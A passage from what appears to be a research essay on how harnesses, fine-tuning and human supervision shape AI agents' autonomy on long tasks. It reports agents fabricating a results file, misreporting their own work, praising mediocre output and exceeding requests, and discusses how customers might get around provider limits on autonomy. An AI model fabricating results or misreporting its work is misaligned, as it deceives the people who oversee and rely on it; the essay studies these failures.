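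Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether the presentation of the error affects this decision, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In their first experiment, five of six models repeated a call after a temporary error in at most 37 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call from the transcript and restated the error as a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly to recoverable errors.

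The sixth model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a different problem. With the failed call removed, it kept trying even when the error could not be fixed. Ending the note with an order not to call any tool again made no difference in any of 60 cases. When the researchers put the message in a new user turn after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. Such large changes from rearranging a conversation suggest that these models could choose the right action but often didn't.

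The researchers' final version keeps the failed call and adds a user turn that restates the error and gives one sentence of advice, such as that a retry should succeed. They built it into the software that runs the model, and this software uses fixed rules to recognise errors. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, it raised the success rate on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary faults, and on one set of these Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3 to 43 percent. With permanent faults, the model only had to stop to be counted as successful.

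The rules gave the right advice for only 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, so a better detector could probably achieve more. When the researchers used a program that was given the type of every fault, success was another 17 to 19 points higher. However, the advice replaces some of the model's own reasoning. A note that a retry should work provides the diagnosis that a supervising developer would otherwise have made.

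On another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, the notes had no measurable effect. Its 24 tasks include silent corruption, where a tool returns wrong data without an error message, so the rules have nothing to detect. But scores did not improve on the visible failures either. Woo and colleagues point out that a note affects a single decision, while the benchmark scores the final result of a long task. One good decision after an error may not save the task.

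The notes also made a coding agent more honest in a small test with two Qwen models. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the notes, but made up a results file in 5 of the 12 runs without them.

### Harnesses that supply whole skills

A harness can do much more than reword errors. AI Engineer (2026), which covers talks for software developers, describes the one Anthropic published in November 2025 for jobs such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack. An agent first turns the request into a list of features that records whether each one passes its tests. It also sets up a progress file and a Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the code. Another agent then builds one feature at a time.

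Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be running out of context, so Anthropic had the harness start a fresh session at intervals. In each new session, the model read the notes from the last one and carried on. The harness made up for weaknesses in all four skills. The feature list provided much of the plan, fresh sessions replaced persistence, the test marks helped with self-monitoring, and the stored versions let the model undo mistakes.

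An engineer at Anthropic later built a harness with three agents, all running on Claude. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the program. An evaluator opens the program in a browser, clicks through it like a user, and sends it back if it falls short on any of several criteria. The engineer included the evaluator because agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than the generator self-critical.

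The evaluator and the generator are the same model with different instructions, so the model already had the ability to find the faults. At first, however, the evaluator would find a real fault, dismiss it as unimportant, and approve the work. To correct this, the engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. In effect, the engineer built human judgement into the harness in advance, so nobody had to supply it during the job.

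The engineer tested the harness by asking for a program that makes simple video games. Claude Opus 4.5 alone produced one that looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. With the harness, the games were playable, if rough, and the run cost more than 20 times as much. This is only one engineer's impression of two runs, so it can't show how large the benefit usually is. Simpler harnesses take much less work to build. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can make a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file listing the tasks. He thinks most of what the large companies add makes such agents recoverable, secure and easier to monitor.

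Better models made parts of these harnesses unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early, so the fresh sessions became "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into separate features, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours. The evaluator still caught serious gaps in a music program, including a record button that didn't record. But it was now useful only for tasks near the limit of what the model could do alone.

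METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found a similar limit. Neither of these specialised harnesses gave longer time horizons than METR's default harnesses, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of the defaults simply lets the model act, see the result and act again. Elaborate harnesses seem to help most when they make up for a skill the model lacks, and less once the model has learned it in training.

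A harness also depends on the model's own skills, since notes between sessions help only if the model writes good ones. Letta, the company behind the test of recovery from another model's failures, ran a private benchmark of this skill with a language model as the judge. GLM-5.2, which does well on coding benchmarks, was among the weakest models at writing and repairing its own memory. Weaker models tended to add each new correction to the end of a file instead of working out a general rule. Letta again has a commercial interest in the result, so independent confirmation would be valuable. If the result holds, a notes file alone would not make GLM-5.2 a good long-running agent, even though it is good at coding.

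### Harnesses that hide a skill

The wrong harness can make a model look worse at long tasks than it is. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with a harness that carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations.

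OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI ran on the public tasks. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept and long conversations summarised, so a harness that discards the reasoning removes something they have learned to rely on. The better harness therefore did not add a skill that training had left out. A developer who wants to release a model that is weak at working alone cannot take a low score in one harness as proof that the model is weak in all of them.

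### A few thousand examples

Changing the model itself takes more resources. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. To make an agent, developers usually train the model to imitate records of another agent at work.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on three separate parts of software repair: finding the files that needed changing, writing the repair, and writing a test that reproduced the fault. As in *SWE-RL*, the model did each part in a single response, and other software put the parts together. This system fixed 60.4 percent of the faults on SWE-bench Verified when it chose among 40 repairs using 40 tests, and 48 percent with one repair and one test.

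The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. The model could now choose its own steps and decide when it had finished. It fixed 48.6 percent of the faults in a single attempt, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Training on the separate parts first greatly reduced the data needed for this last stage. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, the model they had started from, directly on the agent records, and it took about 400 million tokens to reach its best score. The model trained on the parts first matched that score with about 8 million tokens, or roughly 100 records. If a developer trained a model only on short coding problems to keep it from working autonomously, someone else might be able to make it a passable agent with a hundred examples.

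The prepared model's advantage came mostly from better coding. Yang and colleagues ran both fine-tuned models three times on each of the 500 faults and checked whether the code was correct when the agent first finished editing, before it reran any tests. At that point the prepared model had 605 correct repairs and the original had 484. By the end, they had 718 and 578. So 121 of the prepared model's 140 additional successes came from better first repairs, and only 19 from testing and revising afterwards. This fits the earlier calculation, in which greater accuracy let a model complete longer tasks even though its error recovery didn't improve.

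However, the prepared model had already been trained on a lot of agent work before it reached the 5,016 records. An earlier stage of its training included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent sessions, which the researchers gave four times the normal weight, so they made up about 40 billion of the stage's 150 billion tokens. The researchers also inserted moments in which the agent opened the wrong file and realised that it didn't need to change it. The 100 examples may therefore have brought back a way of working that the model had already learned.

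The original Qwen model is better evidence that agency is easy to add, because it had none of this preparation, although its general training may have included some records of agents. After fine-tuning on all 5,016 records, it fixed 39 percent of the faults over the three runs.

### Seventy-eight examples

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, argue that autonomy comes from a few well-chosen examples rather than large amounts of data. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks, retrying each until it succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned separate versions of GLM-4.5 (355 billion parameters) on the resulting records and on each of three existing collections. They tested every version on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks in which the model has up to three rounds to meet the user's requirements.

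| Examples used to fine-tune GLM-4.5 | Number | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% |
| Coding agents | 10,000 | 47.8% |
| Web agents | 7,610 | 36.7% |
| CC-Bench records | 260 | 29.2% |

The 78 examples raised the score by 28.4 percentage points. (The paper's headline figure of 53.7 percent is LIMI's relative improvement over the model trained on 10,000 examples.) The model also met 71.7 percent of the requirements in its first response, up from 37.8 percent, so the gain doesn't depend on users' corrections in later rounds.

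Fine-tuning on 78 examples probably did not teach GLM-4.5 to work alone. Its developers had already built it for agentic tasks, reasoning and coding. The examples came from the same command-line harness that the researchers used for the test, and GLM-4.5 seems to have been bad at using it. On seven other tests, the unmodified model averaged 48.7 percent without the harness and 42.1 percent with it. Fine-tuning raised the average with the harness to 45.6 percent but hardly changed the average without it. At least some of what the model learned was probably how to use this harness.

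The 78 training examples may also overlap with the test. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the kind of request they used with one for building the board game Gomoku, starting with a plain board and ending with an expert computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench tasks is the same. If that request was among the 78, the test partly measured how well the model remembered it.

The same examples raised the score of a smaller model, GLM-4.5-Air, from 17.0 to 34.3 percent, still well below the larger model's score before fine-tuning. A few examples can therefore greatly improve how a model uses its abilities, but they don't make up for weaker abilities. They also seem to do little harm. The fine-tuned GLM-4.5 did at least as well as the original on standard coding tests, so adding autonomy this way need not make a model less useful as an assistant.

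### What the cheap routes leave out

Laboratories would have little reason to train for autonomy on a large scale if it were this easy to add. OpenAI included varied examples of agents' work in GPT-4.1's training, and its *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes further work on tool use and on understanding long contexts. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of large-scale work on initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment. These statements are only weak evidence of large-scale training for autonomy, because OpenAI does not disclose how much of the effort went into long tasks.

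Test scores give a better idea of what imitation leaves out. Kimi-Dev scored 48.6 percent, well below the 62.3 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it had imitated, and the 74.9 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. Differences in general ability probably account for part of these gaps. Yang and colleagues also explain why going beyond imitation is difficult. Developers need thousands of environments in which real software runs, the model often gets a success or failure signal only at the end of a task, and reinforcement learning often becomes unstable when a task takes more than a few dozen steps.

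Both fine-tuning studies also depended on expensive training by other developers, because their examples came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, which were already good at working alone. If no laboratory trained such models, there would be far fewer records to imitate. Once one does, others can copy part of the result for very little money. Restraint by a single developer would therefore achieve much less than restraint by all the leading ones.

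### Public weights and access through a provider

Qwen 2.5 and GLM-4.5 have public weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up these models, run them and train them further. The researchers did not need the developers' permission to turn these models into better agents. The 5,016 records of Claude's work were also public. A developer can't recall every copy of weights it has published, so all three kinds of change stay available to anyone with enough computing power.

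People who can reach a model only through its provider can still write instructions and build harnesses. Woo and colleagues put their error notes into software for running open models, but a customer's own program could make the same change to a conversation before sending it to the provider. Customers can fine-tune a model only if the provider allows it. OpenAI lets them fine-tune GPT-4.1 on their own examples. A provider that wanted to hold autonomy back could refuse examples of agents at work, or not offer fine-tuning for its best models.

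The provider also controls the model's hidden reasoning. Astra needed a harness that kept this reasoning between requests to score 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the provider could prevent that by discarding the reasoning after each answer. This might weaken the model at long tasks without affecting single answers, which is the separation a developer would want. But customers might find a way around it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's own harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 percent, although the result is unverified and may not come from the same set of tasks.

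Limiting the length of a session would probably be less effective. Anthropic's harness continued work across sessions by having each new session read a progress file, and any customer can do the same. The provider could look for customers who keep reopening such files, but a developer who uses the model as an assistant on the same project every day would look much the same.

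## What people supply when they work with AI

A person who works with an AI system can make up for skills it lacks, but this takes time. Records of real use show how people spend that time, and experiments with and without a helper show how much difference the help makes.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude models, many of them in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval. New users did so in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of *turns*, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.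 Anthropic suggests that beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

When a user has auto-approved every action and doesn't interrupt, the AI technically works autonomously for that turn. But the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, after which the user could look at the result, so most of this work was still close to assistive use.

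Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases). This category includes both facts only the user knew and mistakes the agent should have caught. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which can mean it was persisting when it should have stopped. Giving up too early was not among the common reasons, because users can't interrupt an agent that has already stopped. They would send another message instead. Interruption rates are therefore a poor measure of how often people supply persistence.

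In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their main reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or had changed more than they asked for (51 percent). Much of what these developers supplied was knowledge of what they wanted, which is not one of the four skills. An agent can't discover an unstated preference by persisting or by planning further ahead. It has to guess well or ask, and knowing when to ask takes self-monitoring. Fifty-seven percent of the developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

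It is unclear how often agents ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports Anthropic's figures for the most complex tasks as questions in 16.4 percent of turns and interruptions in 7.1 percent. But in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5 percent. The two studies covered different users and months, and both relied on language models for much of their labelling. Anthropic concedes that even a high rate of questions wouldn't show that the agent asked them at the right moments.

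### Mistakes that people catch

Interruptions are only a small part of what supervisors do. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, users rejected the result, corrected it or reported a failure in about 46 percent of their messages. The rate was about the same whether the agent wrote nearly all of the code the user kept or none of it.

*Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) describes one project in which the developer sent 317 substantive messages over ten weeks. Of these, 57 (18 percent) corrected a mistake by the agent, and only three involved a mistake by the developer. The agent took about 28 actions for every message, so the developer could not have checked every action in detail.

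Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what people object to. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, including an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, and kept 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. Some episodes had more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
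| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% |

Misreporting is the clearest failure of self-monitoring on the list. Typically, the agent said a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was wrong. Misdiagnosis is partly a failure of planning, since in 41 percent of those cases the agent had acted before gathering enough information. The two most common problems are more about following and interpreting instructions, which any assistant has to do.

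Developers noticed most of the mistakes that Tang and colleagues studied. The researchers could see how an episode ended in only 1,504 cases. In 91 percent of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 3 percent. The study counted a mistake only if a developer complained about it, so the 3 percent figure leaves out mistakes that agents quietly repaired. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents recover on their own, and it doesn't conflict with the much higher rates of self-repair in records of agents using desktop programs. Agents corrected themselves more often after malformed commands, in about a fifth of the cases with a known ending, probably because the computer reports such errors immediately.

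Problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. The increase in that share is uncertain because it was not statistically significant within either of the two kinds of coding tool in the study. If the increase is real, agents have improved faster at coding than at judging whether their code works, which would be some evidence that the two skills can develop at different speeds. It would also mean that people supervising agents were dealing with the effects of the slower progress in judgment.

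About 90 percent of the episodes did no more than waste the developer's effort or reduce their trust, and only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to developers catching problems before they spread, but doubt that continuous review can keep up as people delegate longer jobs. In command-line tools, where people tend to delegate more, the damage more often reached the wider project or systems outside it.

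### Help with long tasks

Most of these sessions are short exchanges, so they show little about tasks that take hours. OpenAI looked at its own researchers' use of coding agents on longer tasks. Between January and July 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI adds that agents still need "significant human steering" on complex tasks. But researchers may have intervened because they had a better idea or changed the request, so some of these tasks might have succeeded anyway. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, and without knowing how often people intervened in those, we can't tell how much an intervention improves the chance of success. Just under half of the successes came without any intervention, so the agents could sometimes do several hours' worth of human work unaided.

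High-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so the researchers supplied the longest-range planning. This doesn't prove that the agents couldn't have done this planning, since OpenAI may have wanted people to make those decisions.

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per internal Claude Code session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better error recovery could explain both changes, but so could better coding, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction.

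### Adding a helper to the same agent

Researchers can measure what a helper contributes by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the helper. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, did this with a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user can edit its plan before it starts, take over its browser, or answer its questions. In the measurements, a language model played the user. Twelve people also tried the system, but only in a study of what it was like to use.

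Agents running on GPT-4o attempted 162 research tasks from GAIA. Working alone, they completed 30.3 percent. They completed 42.6 percent with help from a simulated user running on o4-mini, a stronger model, and 51.9 percent with help from one that also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each task. People doing the tasks themselves complete about 92 percent.

These figures give both *U* and *S* for the same system, which few studies do, but the gain from 30.3 to 51.9 percent probably overstates the value of supervision. Whenever the agents failed to give a final answer, the simulated user gave one instead. This happened in 18 percent of tasks, and the plan the user worked from often contained the correct answer. If all the user's answers were right, and the agents would have failed all of those tasks without them, those answers would account for 18 of the 21.6 points. Mozannar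 and colleagues point out that real users could have helped more, since they can step in at any time.

The agents failed 48 percent of the tasks even with a human-written plan available, so a lack of planning was not their only weakness. They asked for help in just 10 percent of the tasks, partly because the researchers had instructed them to interrupt the user as little as possible. But the low rate also shows how a helper's knowledge can go unused if an agent doesn't detect that it is stuck.

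An earlier study, *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), had 99 real users work with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, data analysis and the literature review sections of research papers. The users then compared the results with what a fully autonomous agent had produced from the initial request. They preferred the joint work in 86 percent of cases for travel, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for literature reviews.

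The participants judged work they had helped produce, which may have made them more favourable to it. They could also tell the agent things that were not in the initial request, such as which cities they wanted to visit. Some of the advantage therefore came from information that no autonomous agent would have had, however skilled.

The real users in the same study supplied persistence, as a comparison with its simulated users helps to show. With a language model playing the user and a limit of 30 steps, agents that had to collaborate often finished fewer tasks than agents working alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, finished 99 percent of its travel plans alone but only 68 percent with the simulated user, though the plans it finished with the user were better. With real people, every task got finished, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the participants' efforts to make sure of it.

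People could not fully make up for the agent's weak self-monitoring. In 40 percent of the sessions with real people, the agent lost track of the state of the task or the conversation. In one of these, it kept running into the same errors in its code without asking for help or using the person's suggestions. Adding a small piece of self-monitoring helped the agent as an assistant. In the simulations, GPT-4o's finished work improved on all three kinds of task when the agent had an extra step to decide whether to act, send a message or wait.

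### When assistance slows people down

If a supervisor could easily make up for what a model lacks, a model that does well alone should help an expert a great deal. METR (2026) reports on two trials that tested how much AI helps experienced open-source developers. In early 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and most of the tasks would take an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

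Goedecke reports in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* that the developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and thought AI was making them faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fix most of the faults on SWE-bench Verified by itself, so a strong unsupervised score did not guarantee faster assisted work. However, the tasks were different, and a fix that passes a benchmark's tests may still fall short of what a project's owner wants.

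METR began a new trial in August 2025, with more recent tools. Ten of the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants didn't submit some tasks for the same reason. One explained that he didn't want to risk having to spend 20 hours doing a job by hand if AI could finish it in 2. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

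Other estimates from 2026 are higher but depend on more assumptions. A separate METR analysis (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. For seven of METR's technical staff, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the analyst believes the true productivity gain is much smaller. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

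The 2025 slowdown was therefore probably temporary, and it was measured in a single small trial. But it shows that the time a person spends prompting, waiting, checking and fixing can cancel out the benefit of a capable model.

### The cost of checking

A simple formula, offered here as an illustration, shows when this happens. Suppose a task takes a developer *h* minutes by hand. With an assistant, she spends *a* minutes on prompting and waiting and *c* minutes on checking the result. The result is right with probability *p*, and if it is wrong she does the task herself. Her average time is

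*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*,

so the assistant saves time only if *a* + *c* is less than *ph*.

If *a* is 5, *c* is 20 and *p* is 0.7, a task that takes an hour by hand takes 43 minutes on average with the assistant. An expert who knows the code well might do the same task by hand in 30 minutes, but she would take 34 on average with the assistant, so it would slow her down even though it saves a colleague time. This might have happened in METR's 2025 trial, although the trial's overall result can't confirm it.

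The same approach can show how the missing skills affect supervised work. The calculation in the theoretical section assumed that catching errors takes a person no time, which made self-recovery look strongly autonomy-specific. Suppose the developer has six hours and a list of tasks that would each take her an hour by hand. The model gets 70 percent of them right at first and 90 percent after repairing some of its own errors. It also marks half of its results as certain, and these are always right, so she checks only the other half. Her average time per task is 5 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes, so she can finish 17 tasks.

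The table shows what happens when the model lacks one skill at a time. A model without persistence stops three times per task and needs a message to continue, which takes her a minute each time. The last column applies the working test, so a positive number means the skill matters more for a model working alone.

| Model | Minutes per task | Share of 17 tasks done with her | Share of tasks done alone | Working test |
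|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all three skills | 21 | 100% | 90% | – |
| Doesn't mark certain results | 31 | 68% | 90% | −32 |
| Doesn't repair its errors | 33 | 64% | 70% | −16 |
| Stops early | 24 | 88% | 0% | +78 |

Persistence can easily be held back without making the model a worse assistant. Error recovery can't, because every error the model leaves behind adds an hour to the developer's work. Self-monitoring is the worst candidate for holding back, because the marks that show where the model is uncertain save her a third of her time per task but don't change how many tasks it gets right alone. A real agent would benefit somewhat more from self-monitoring, since it could try again when uncertain or avoid a risky step.

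The result depends on how busy the supervisor is. If she had only six tasks to do in the six hours, she would finish them all with any of these models, and error recovery would pass the test with a score of +20. So a supervisor with time to spare can make up for poor error recovery, but most people use an assistant to save time.

Evidence from real use suggests that error recovery helps developers who supervise an AI agent. *Wink* (2026) describes a system added to a coding assistant that thousands of developers use in their editor. The system runs alongside the agent and sends it a correction when it seems to have drifted from its instructions or to be calling a tool incorrectly. In a randomised comparison on live traffic, the system significantly reduced failed tool calls, tokens per session, and how often engineers had to intervene. The corrections came from outside the agent, so the comparison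 doesn't show whether the model itself got better at recovering. But users would presumably benefit in the same way from an agent that didn't need these corrections.

The SWE-chat data give some idea of how much work falls to users. Only 59 percent of the agents' code ended up in the users' saved versions, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. In sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the saved code, 100 saved lines cost a median of $2.71 and took 10.7 minutes. Where the person and the agent both contributed, the figures were $0.92 and 5.5 minutes. Baumann and colleagues take this as a sign that the push for full autonomy may be counterproductive. However, the comparison favours shared work because it includes the lines people wrote themselves, which used no tokens, and leaves out the time they spent coding outside the session.

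An automatic security check on the saved code found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote almost everything, 0.15 when the work was shared, and 0.12 when people wrote it all. Users objected to the agent's work about as often in all three cases, so their objections alone can't explain the difference. People who write some of the code may read the rest more carefully, or they may be working on different kinds of projects. A model that could find these flaws itself would be safer to use with or without a supervisor.

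### Demand for agents that keep going

When a developer works with one agent at a time and is there whenever it stops, persistence is the skill they can most easily supply themselves, so it looks like the easiest to leave out of an assistant. But many people stopped working this way in 2026.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day they worked themselves. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the staff. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. If each of four agents stopped every ten minutes, the researcher would have to restart one every two and a half minutes and would get little else done. Agents that give up early are therefore a nuisance to such a researcher even though she is supervising them.

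Other users are also letting agents do more on their own. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns in Claude Code went from under 25 minutes to over 45. Their length rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were partly responsible. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In the SWE-chat data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the saved code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months.

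Developers are also selling agents to people who don't program. Anthropic says its product Cowork makes agents more accessible, and expects more autonomous and higher-stakes uses to follow. These users may find it harder to supply the skills an agent lacks. A programmer can check an agent's code by running tests, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a great deal of effort. People who can't easily check the work have more reason to want an agent that monitors itself, and people who delegate to save time want one that keeps going. Holding these skills back would therefore deny customers something they want.
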